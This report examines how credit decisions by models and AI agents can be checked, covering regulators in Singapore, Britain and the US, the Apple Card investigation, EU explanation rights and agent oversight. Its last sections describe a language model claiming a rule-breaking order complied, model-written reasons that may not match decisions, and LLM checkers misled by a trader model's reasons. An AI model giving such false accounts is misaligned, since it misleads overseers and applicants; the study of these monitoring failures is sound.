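The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) wrote its guidelines specifically for AI. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and those on controls throughout a system's life by 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The first stage includes an inventory of the AI an institution uses, listing each system's approved uses, training data and the people accountable for it.

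The US and Singaporean approaches would probably treat the $50 million loan portfolio differently. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) explains that an institution in Singapore can rely on basic policies only if poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the company, its customers or other stakeholders. MAS also names credit decisions as an area that needs stricter scrutiny. A bank there would struggle to treat a model that decides thousands of loan applications as minor, however small the portfolio. But a lender might argue that an old-fashioned scorecard isn't AI, which would not work under rules written for models.

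Institutions in Singapore also remain accountable for AI that a third party built or runs. If an institution can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service (The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026)). That would give a bank's validators a stronger argument than they have in the United States. Ignoring a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can count it against an institution when assessing its risk.

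### Skills and powers

All of these rules depend on someone being able to do the checking. Participants in the Bank of England's meetings said that a shortage of AI skills may be one reason the risk staff who review new systems are so cautious about AI. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and that some had no formal process to test, challenge and approve AI (National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026)). The FCA gave these as examples and did not say how common such firms were.

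Supervisors also have gaps in their powers and guidance. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, could not examine the companies that supply them with technology, and that its guidance on model risk was too limited. A credit union that buys a model may therefore rely on the vendor's claims about it, which the NCUA can't check by examining the vendor.

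British supervisors gain powers over a supplier only after the Treasury designates it as a critical third party. In April 2026, Meg Hillier, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that these powers were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). The regime is meant for companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system, such as large cloud providers, so even if fully used it would probably not cover a small vendor of credit models.

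Maddock-Jones, in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*, reports that the committee had also concluded that the supervisors' approach to AI exposed the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm." Replying for the Bank of England, deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see" (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

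The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the same committee in October that the FCA wasn't asking for new powers over AI for now and wanted to make full use of those it had. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. That should improve access by alerting the FCA to errors it might otherwise miss. But firms can only report the errors they notice, and the survey found that ongoing monitoring was less common than checks before launch.

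### The Apple Card investigation

New York's investigation of the Apple Card shows how much a supervisor with access, skill and power can establish. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then described a similar experience. The two men could compare only their own limits with their wives', and customer service couldn't explain the difference.

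Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions for the Apple Card, is a bank chartered in New York, so the New York State Department of Financial Services had authority over it. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how it reviewed several thousand pages of records, questioned both Apple and Goldman, and interviewed customers who had complained. The department also obtained underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. The report describes Goldman's system as a complex underwriting model, which could mean machine learning or an ordinary regression.

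The department's specialists analysed the data with regression, which compares men and women while holding other characteristics constant. Suppose a bank gives everyone with a long credit history a $10,000 limit and everyone else $4,000. If 60% of men and 40% of women have long histories, the average limit is $7,600 for men and $6,400 for women. The $1,200 difference disappears when the analyst compares only people with similar histories.

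The department found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination and no violation through disparate impact (a neutral policy producing unequal results for a protected group). At the department's request, Goldman explained its decision for each person who had complained, citing factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. These decisions appeared consistent with the bank's policy. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores, and in some couples only one was named on the mortgage.

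The sample is so large that a simple comparison would probably detect a difference in approval rates of half a percentage point, assuming half of the applicants were women and the bank approved about half of each group. The uncertainty comes from choices in the analysis rather than from chance. The department's account of the regression doesn't list the characteristics held constant or give the size of any remaining difference, so an outsider can't repeat the test.

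This account also doesn't explain how the analysts knew each applicant's sex. US lenders generally may not ask for it on a credit card application, so analysts often infer it from first names. Wrong guesses make a real gap look smaller. If the groups are equal in size and the method mislabels 10% of each, a true gap of $1,000 in average limits will appear as $800.

The investigation also couldn't determine whether using those characteristics was fair. In the example above, the bank treats identical histories identically, but women get $1,200 less on average. Whether that is justified depends on how well a long history predicts repayment, and on whether another model could predict it equally well with a smaller gap. The department acknowledged that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualify for less credit, at higher cost, than white men. It stressed that its finding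 did not prove otherwise, and called for stronger laws against discrimination in lending and changes to credit scoring.

Checking one product took a lot of work. About 16 months passed between the first complaints and the report, and the department supervises about 1,500 banking and other financial institutions and nearly 1,800 insurance companies. It regularly examines state-chartered banks for fair lending, but this investigation began because well-known people complained in public. An applicant without an audience might not have prompted one.

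The department was more critical of how Goldman had treated its customers. At launch, customers had to wait six months to appeal their credit limit. After the complaints, the bank raised both wives' limits to match their husbands', then dropped the rule, all within days. This showed that it could have reviewed such cases sooner. The department blamed some of the trouble on pressure to meet a launch date. Apple and Goldman later added an explanation of credit decisions to the card's website and started a program that tells some refused applicants how to qualify. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled, and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them.

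Federal law required Goldman to give reasons only to people it refused credit. Goldman could explain the complainants' results when the department asked, but customers who got a card with a surprisingly low limit had no right to the same explanation.

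## Can the customer check or contest the decision?

Goldman Sachs explained individual Apple Card decisions because a regulator asked it to, but most refused applicants have to request an explanation themselves. An applicant knows some things better than the lender does, such as whether a debt on her credit report is hers, but she can't see the model or find out whether similar borrowers repaid.

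Suppose a lender puts a customer's chance of default at 14% and refuses anyone above 12%. With correct data and a sound model, the estimate would have been 9% and she would have got the loan. She would get the same refusal whether her credit report included a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, or her data were right and the model exaggerated the risk of people like her.

### What an American lender must tell her

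In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, who is entitled to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the bureau that supplied it, and the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy.

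Suppose the notice gives "too much debt compared with income" as the main reason. If the customer's credit report includes someone else's debt, this reason helps her find the error. She can then dispute the debt with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate. But if the error is in how much risk the model assigns to her debt, the stated reason is still true, because she does have that much debt.

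The notice can also miss a data error. Explanation methods often disagree about the order of a model's middle-ranking factors, so a debt recorded in error might rank fifth and be left off the notice.

Correcting the report doesn't reverse the refusal. Federal law gives the customer no general right to have a person review the decision, so she may have to apply again.

If the customer suspects discrimination, a notice about her own application is little help, because she would need to know how the lender treated other people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also moved to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, the federal rule it writes, starting with a proposal in November 2025. That would make it hard for her to use the regulation against a model that exaggerates one group's risk but never uses a forbidden variable. State law may still help, as it did in the Massachusetts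 case against Earnest.

### Would a fuller explanation help?

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this for Britain's FCA. The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What participants saw |
| --- | --- |
| Data list | All the data available to the algorithm, including items it ignored, with the source of each and the average for past applicants |
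| Factor list | Only the data that the algorithm considered, how important each item was, and whether it helped or hurt |
| Combined | The factor list, plus sources and averages |
| Combined with rule | The same, plus the exact rule behind the decision |

Each participant judged five invented credit card applications as if they were the applicant and the profile was accurate. They could accept or challenge each decision, and they earned money for every correct answer. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors.

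The algorithm was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, which the researchers had built from real British credit files to predict missed payments. One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrong refusals:

- **Wrong input:** the algorithm counted a debt collection account that didn't appear in the applicant's profile.
- **Flawed logic, one factor:** it refused someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their credit limit, purely because of debt collection.
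- **Flawed logic, missing factors:** it refused someone without considering important facts such as their income of £280,000.

The table gives the share of participants who judged each decision correctly. Some figures may be a point out because of rounding.

| Decision | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined with rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
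| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong input | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Flawed logic, one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Flawed logic, missing factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

The data list made the wrong input slightly harder to spot, perhaps because it was longer. For the correct refusal, the data list had six rows and the factor list had one, according to the *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025). Still, more than nine in ten participants in every group caught the wrong input.

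Flawed logic is harder to detect because nothing in the explanation contradicts the applicant's profile. Participants had to decide whether a lender should refuse someone with those finances. The data list may have helped by showing each figure beside the average for past applicants, such as about £43,000 for income. The factor list left out anything the algorithm had ignored, so participants could find the missing income only in the profile.

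Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had been followed rather than whether it made sense. Adding the exact rule lowered detection of the one-factor error from 71% to 59%, which fits this explanation. The researchers call their explanations hypotheses because they hadn't designed the experiment to find out why the results differed.

People with the data list accepted the correct refusal about as often as everyone else, so they weren't challenging every refusal. But that refusal was an easy case, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit limit. The experiment can't show how many borderline refusals people would have challenged wrongly.

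Which explanation works better depends on what usually causes wrong refusals. If the two kinds of flawed logic are equally common, the data list catches 64% of logic errors on average and the factor list about 55.5%. The factor list catches 2 percentage points more of the wrong inputs, so it catches more errors overall only if bad data cause more than about 81% of wrong refusals.

Participants' confidence didn't match their performance. Only 72% of those with the data list felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups. A lender that chose the explanation that made customers feel most confident would probably choose a worse one.

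Detection rates are likely to be lower for real refusals, because participants had an accurate profile beside the explanation, were warned about errors and were paid for correct answers. The researchers also counted a decision as wrong when it disagreed with their own prediction, though a real lender might reasonably refuse a high earner with a recent debt collection account.

The lender in the experiment added another obstacle by telling applicants it would reconsider only if they gave a "valid, appropriate reason." Being assigned someone else's debt by mistake clearly qualifies. An applicant who thinks the model gives too much weight to debt would struggle to prove it.

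Fewer than half of the participants in every group understood that the algorithm only flagged risky applications for staff to review. In the EU, an applicant's rights can depend on whether an algorithm only flags applications or also decides them.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest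 the decision.

Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, which makes it unclear who made the decision. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

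The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges wanted to close a legal gap in which the bureau could decline to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally didn't know how the bureau had calculated it.

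The protection therefore depends on how banks use the score. If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score is in effect the decision. If its staff approve 40 of every 100 after considering other evidence, the score probably isn't the decision. In that case, the applicant can't use Article 22 against the bureau, but she can still ask for her data.

The ruling didn't establish whether OQ's data were wrong or SCHUFA's model was sound. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the exception's conditions. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018. The regulator rejected her complaint in 2020, and the EU ruling came more than three years later, so even a successful legal challenge can take far longer than most applicants can wait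 for a loan.

### What counts as an explanation

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned how much a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her made her credit look very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained enough, but the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the judgment.

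An expert appointed by another court thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year.

The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a form CK can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this requirement. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. CK could also demand an explanation of why the rating used against her differed from the one she had been given.

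In the opening example, the lender might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the debt. If she doesn't recognise the debt, she has found the error. If the debt is hers and the model is at fault, the explanation is still accurate, but she learns only what to change to get a loan, not that the lender should already have given her one.

The British experiment gives some support to the Court's preference for a simple explanation, because adding the exact rule made people worse at spotting flawed logic. But an expert helping the applicant could do much more with a formula than she could, and would have little to test with only a short summary.

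A company can't withhold an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A judge may therefore see a formula that the applicant never sees, and can check whether the company's explanation matches it. To find out whether the formula overstates the applicant's risk, the judge would also need the outcomes of past loans and someone able to analyse them.

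### Could Article 22 change?

The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One effect would have been to let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The change appeared to have been dropped from the first draft that member states discussed in early 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the change.

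Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises several changes to the GDPR but doesn't mention Article 22. This suggests that the rewording stayed out of the agreed position, though a summary isn't conclusive. The European Parliament had yet to agree its own position, which it must do before it can negotiate with the Council (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing Article 22 applies until the two adopt a change.

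Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes another proposed change, which would let a company treat a request for personal data as excessive if it can show an abusive intention, such as sending many similar requests solely to harm the company. This should not affect a single applicant who asks for her own file. But if 1,000 refused applicants requested their data together so that a researcher could look for a fault in the model, the lender might wrongly claim that they meant to cause harm. They would then have to answer that claim before seeing any data.

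### Who has to look again

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a broader right than Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. An applicant can demand human intervention whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee took the final decision. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give her point of view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her about these rights and how to contest the result.

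Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the necessary laws and must apply them from 20 November 2026. France adopted its rules in September 2025. If a state is late, an applicant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private lender, so she would have to rely on Article 22 or existing national law.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to design them so that staff can understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This duty will apply to credit systems from 2 December 2027. It should make a competent review easier, but it doesn't give an applicant the right to demand one.

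Article 86 gives her the right to ask the lender what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it is most useful for loans outside the credit directive, such as mortgages. She probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either, because it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, even though it isn't one of the delayed design duties. As in Singapore, a lender may also argue that a simple scorecard isn't AI.

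Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. It allows most automated decisions with significant effects if the company has safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. A refused applicant must be able to get information about the decision, make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if the original decision had no "meaningful human involvement," so a lender can avoid them by giving a person a real part in the decision.

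California's privacy regulations set a more detailed test of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Much of the data in loan applications is exempt from the California law because federal financial privacy law covers it, so many applicants won't benefit.

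The Californian test is useful even where it doesn't apply. An employee who has to clear 200 applications in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That employee may have full authority to change decisions but no time to analyse them, so they would fail the test.

In all of these systems, the reviewer normally works for the company that made the decision. How much they can help depends on the error. If the applicant proves that the debt isn't hers, the reviewer can remove it, run the model again, get a risk estimate of 9% and approve the loan. If the model is at fault, the reviewer sees correct data and a correct calculation that gives 14%. They could override the result, but they would need evidence that she is a lower risk than the estimate, and reviewers who rely on instinct often make decisions worse.

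When a customer successfully challenges a refusal, the lender overrides that decision but doesn't change the model. Similar applicants will get the same refusal unless the lender records why challenges succeed and its validators look for patterns in those records.

### Which error would each right reveal?

| Right | Someone else's debt | A model that exaggerates her risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US adverse action notice | Points to it if debt is a listed reason | No |
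| Access to her data or credit report | Yes, if she checks each entry | No |
| Explanation under the GDPR | Probably, if the debt affected the result | Only if the logic looks unreasonable |
| Disclosure of trade secrets to a court or authority | Yes, if someone compares the data with outside records | Possibly, if an expert also gets past outcomes |
| Human review under Article 22, the credit directive or UK law | Yes, if she supplies evidence | Unlikely, though the reviewer may change her result |
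| Article 14 of the AI Act | Only if staff check the data | Possibly, if staff monitor many decisions |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Possibly | Only if the logic looks unreasonable |

People can sometimes recognise a faulty model from a single case, as half the participants with the data list did when the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000. A model that adds five percentage points to the estimated risk of everyone with an unusual work history is much harder to catch, because each refusal looks plausible on its own.

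### How often do people contest a decision and win?

Lenders rarely publish how many applicants challenge automated refusals, or how many succeed. Mistakes in credit reports are better documented. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 consumers who had checked, with expert help, their credit reports from the three main bureaus.

| Result | Share of all participants |
| --- | --- |
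| Disputed at least one potentially important error | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 21% |
| Saw their credit score change | 13% |
| Moved to a lower-risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan | 5% |

About four in five people who disputed something got a correction, but only about one in five moved to a category that might have improved their loan terms. People checking their reports without help would probably find fewer errors. The study is also old, and it tested the accuracy of data, not of models.

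A high success rate among people who complain can hide many uncorrected mistakes. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 people. If 300 of them suspect an error, 60 of those complain and 48 of the complaints succeed, the lender can truthfully report that it upholds 80% of complaints, even though 452 wrong refusals still stand.

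## What changes when a language model or an AI agent makes the decision?

A refused applicant can ask a lender for its main reasons, and a lender with an ordinary credit model can trace those reasons to the model's inputs. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can also write reasons for a refusal, but they may not reflect how it reached that decision. An agent adds another difficulty because it takes a series of actions, such as fetching a credit report, requesting a payslip and sending an offer. Many agents now use a language model to choose those actions, though the agent that changed Aave's settings apparently followed a fixed calculation.

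### What banks use them for

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of authority for AI agents. In lending, an agent may retrieve an applicant's data, recommend terms, issue terms that a person has approved, or approve, refuse and price loans by itself.

Most public evidence is about the lower levels. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that banks' early deployments answer customers' questions, summarise documents and help staff with analysis. Han writes that JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard are deploying groups of agents for wealth management and for purchases that agents initiate, but does not say how much those agents may do without approval.

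Supervisors are still finding out what changes when AI makes the decision. By June, US regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, they wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank would shut an agent down, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

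In November, the OCC told its examiners how to assess generative AI and agents in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds as likely to get closer attention. The OCC evidently thinks banks use such systems or soon will, but it is unclear how many banks let a language model refuse a loan without a person's approval.

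### Answers that vary

A scorecard always gives the same score for the same inputs. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely candidate.

Han tested whether repeated runs gave the same decision on 32 invented cases in lending, trading, portfolio management and money-laundering checks. With the temperature at zero, a small model on a local computer never changed its decision on a case across 320 runs in total. When Han did not fix the settings that control randomness, only 83% of runs gave the most common answer for the case. With ten agents working in a chain, the figure was 74%.

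Claude Opus 5, a large commercial model that runs on its provider's computers, was much steadier, giving the usual answer in 959 of 960 runs. In the other run, it referred a clear credit approval for further review and cited a single missed payment, a reason an applicant would probably have found plausible. Han treats the result only as a counterexample to perfect repeatability, because one case is too few to estimate a rate.

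An auditor who reruns an agent's decision once and gets the same answer has learned little. Suppose the agent approves an applicant 90% of the time. Two runs will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), even though the agent would reject one in ten applicants with that same file. If 59 runs all gave the same answer, the auditor could be 95% confident that the agent departs from it less than 5% of the time.

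### Changes made by the provider

Rerunning a decision also requires the model that made it. Han put the same 32 cases to four releases of Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. The first two gave the same usual answer in every case. In the third and fourth, about three of the 32 answers changed, always towards more caution, such as from "buy" to "hold." The changed answers were in different cases for each release, so a bank that tracked only the number of changes would not know which past decisions to check.

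The provider had also removed a control that a bank might have relied on. Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to zero.

Ordinary credit models also change. In another of Han's tests, refitting one changed an applicant's score by only 0.0092, which was enough to move it across the cut-off. But a bank can keep a copy of its old scorecard, whereas if only the provider holds a model, nobody else can run a release once the provider withdraws it.

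If many lenders depend on the same provider, one update could affect all of them. American mortgage lenders rely heavily on two underwriting systems, both owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies. Han examined 24.4 million applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that these two systems were used in between 78% and 90% of automated decisions each year. Neither system is a language model, and the data don't show whether lenders could rerun old decisions.

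### A chain of actions

A credit score is a single estimate that a lender can later compare with a single outcome, but an agent may take 20 steps to process an application. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 20 will be right only about 82% of the time.

When several AI agents work in sequence, early errors are hard to undo. Suppose one agent summarises a loan applicant's file and leaves out that her income fell because of parental leave. A second agent rates her risk from the summary, and a third refuses the loan. The third agent may reason correctly from what it received, but it can't recover the fact that the first agent left out.

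The arrangement of agents also affects the decision. Han gave one small model the same cases with the temperature at zero, first as a single agent and then as a chain of ten. Each arrangement was consistent with itself, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank could change its lending policy by rearranging the agents, without changing the model or the written rules.

When the random settings were not fixed, 40 agents gave more repeatable answers than five, but largely because the larger system had stopped distinguishing between cases. It escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, including some that a single agent had cleared. The tests used invented cases and mostly small models, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a bank's own system.

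### Reasons that don't match the action

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models trade under fixed rules. Each model explains its order, and an ordinary program then checks whether the rules allow it. In one session, the rules banned trades at prices more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding" the limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule.

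That contradiction is visible because the rule is exact, but a false explanation for refusing a loan is harder to spot. A language model might write that an applicant was refused because she has too much debt. She may well have a lot of debt, even if something else in her file caused the refusal. A US lender must give her the specific main reasons, so if it passes on the model's explanation without testing it, it risks giving her the wrong ones.

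The lender can test the explanation by changing the debt in a copy of the file and running the case many times, since the model's answers vary. If halving the applicant's debt doesn't change how often the model refuses, debt probably wasn't the main reason. The test works only while the lender can still run the same model.

### Why changing a prompt isn't recalibration

When a lender recalibrates a credit model by adding 0.50 to every applicant's log-odds, it knows in advance that a 10% estimate will become 15.5% and that the applicants' ranking will stay the same. The lender can't predict the effect of adding "be more cautious" to a language model's prompt (its written instructions) in the same way. The model might refuse more applicants of all kinds, or refuse more only among those with unusual jobs.

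In ReguSim, one sentence in the prompt told the trading model to be either conservative or aggressive, and the results suggest that the effect can be large and uneven. GPT-6 Astra placed no orders in 85% of its conservative sessions but placed at least one in every aggressive session. The program rejected 3.2% of the model's orders in the conservative sessions and 14.6% in the aggressive ones. The price paths differed between sessions, so the sentence may not account for the whole difference.

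In a separate task, models looked for market manipulation in trading records. Their F1 score combines the share of alerts that were right with the share of manipulative trades found. Rewording and reordering the instructions, with no intended change in meaning, cut Claude Fable's score from 70% to 62%. Another rewording raised it to 72%.

Changing a permission limits the damage from errors without making them rarer. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 invoices and gets 20 wrong. A $500 limit on each payment caps the loss at $10,000, but the agent still gets 2% of invoices wrong. Moving to a new model version is closer to replacing a credit model, so it calls for a new validation.

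A lender can recalibrate a system that contains a language model if some part of the system produces a probability. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype in which a conventional machine-learning model estimates the chance of default, agents gather the lending policy and other evidence, and a person decides. On loans from 2018, recalibration cut the average gap between predicted and observed default rates from 28.6 percentage points to 5.9. The agents also had to send each question to the right tool. They did so in 43 of 45 tests, and shifting the log-odds of default would not correct the two failures.

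A language model can also state a probability itself, and a lender could check how often borrowers given a 10% risk of default defaulted. But correcting the number helps only if the lender's decision depends on it, and an agent could write "10%" and then refuse the loan for some other reason.

### The gap in the American guidance

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies exclude generative AI and agents from SR 26-2 in a footnote, where they call these models "novel and rapidly evolving." They say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide which controls it applies to anything the guidance doesn't cover.

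Under the footnote, the guidance can cover only part of a system. If an agent collects an applicant's data, runs a credit model and sends out the refusal, the guidance covers the credit model but not the agent that chose its inputs and acted on its result. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the footnote doesn't exempt banks from other rules on what they do with AI's output. A lender must still give reasons for a refusal and obey fair lending law, whatever software it uses.

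The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on AI, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by late November 2026. The FDIC has issued a different request, about how it examines banks' information technology. In it, the FDIC mentions agents and asks how examiners can tell careful experiments from unsafe ones, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

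On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for examiners on its own, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for AI. The framework ranks uses of AI by what could go wrong and how much the system can do alone, so a simple agent that can start payments may rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or an outside provider can change it. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, examiners may also look for records that let a bank reconstruct significant actions, and for ways to suspend a system or reverse the harm.

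These are sensible things to look for, and they address much of what Han found. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It also applies only to banks the OCC supervises. State attorneys general want Congress to control agents more closely (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

Singapore's AI guidelines, by contrast, do cover agents, but banks there have until at least October 2027 to meet them. American examiners can use their framework now, but they have no agent-specific standard to enforce.

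### Can one AI system check another?

A bank whose agents make thousands of decisions a day might use another language model to check those decisions. In late September 2026, Luo and colleagues tested this with 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed in earlier sessions of the simulated market. The market's program had accepted half of the orders and rejected the other half. Four language models judged whether each order should go through.

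In the first version of the test, each checker saw only the rules, the state of the account and the order. The second version added the trader's written reasons. The third added those reasons and an instruction to check the order against the cash, holdings and limits, and to check each claim in the reasons. The fourth added the reasons and the program's verdict, but not the instruction. The table gives the share of bad orders that each checker wrongly accepted.

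| Checker | Rules and order | With trader's reasons | With reasons and instruction to check | With reasons and program's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable | 6.3% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Claude Fable made errors on 8 of 128 orders without the trader's reasons, 19 with them, and 2 when it was also instructed to check. The reasons raised its error rate by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 14.7), even though every version of the prompt included a warning not to treat them as authoritative. Adding the instruction to check lowered the rate by 13.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 20.5).

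The evidence from the other models is much weaker. Astra's errors rose by 3.2 points when it saw the reasons, but the interval runs from a fall of 1.6 to a rise of 8.3. Kimi made slightly fewer errors when it saw them. For all three models, the intervals for both effects include zero or end at it. The intervals also aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons. The safest reading is that a trader's explanation can mislead some checkers, and that a bank should test its own checkers.

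The experiment also didn't test any checker that received the instruction but not the trader's reasons, so it's unclear whether hiding the reasons and requiring an explicit check would work even better.

All the wrongly accepted orders broke limits on cash, holdings or borrowing. None broke the limit on price moves or the ban on reselling shares the same day. Each group made up half of the orders that should have been rejected, so Claude Fable wrongly accepted 19 of the 64 orders in the first group, or about 30%. A bank that looked only at the overall error rate of 14.8% would miss this weakness.

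Claude Fable didn't wrongly reject any of the 128 good orders in these three versions, but with so few orders, its true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 2.3%. If 100 of 10,000 orders were bad, a checker with that rate would block nearly 230 of the 9,900 good ones.

A bank can check orders against rules like these without a language model. The correct answers came from a program that applied exact rules to the account, and a bank can run the same kind of program before sending any order. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted 14.2% of the bad orders even after seeing that the program had rejected them, so a bank shouldn't let a checker like that overrule such a program.

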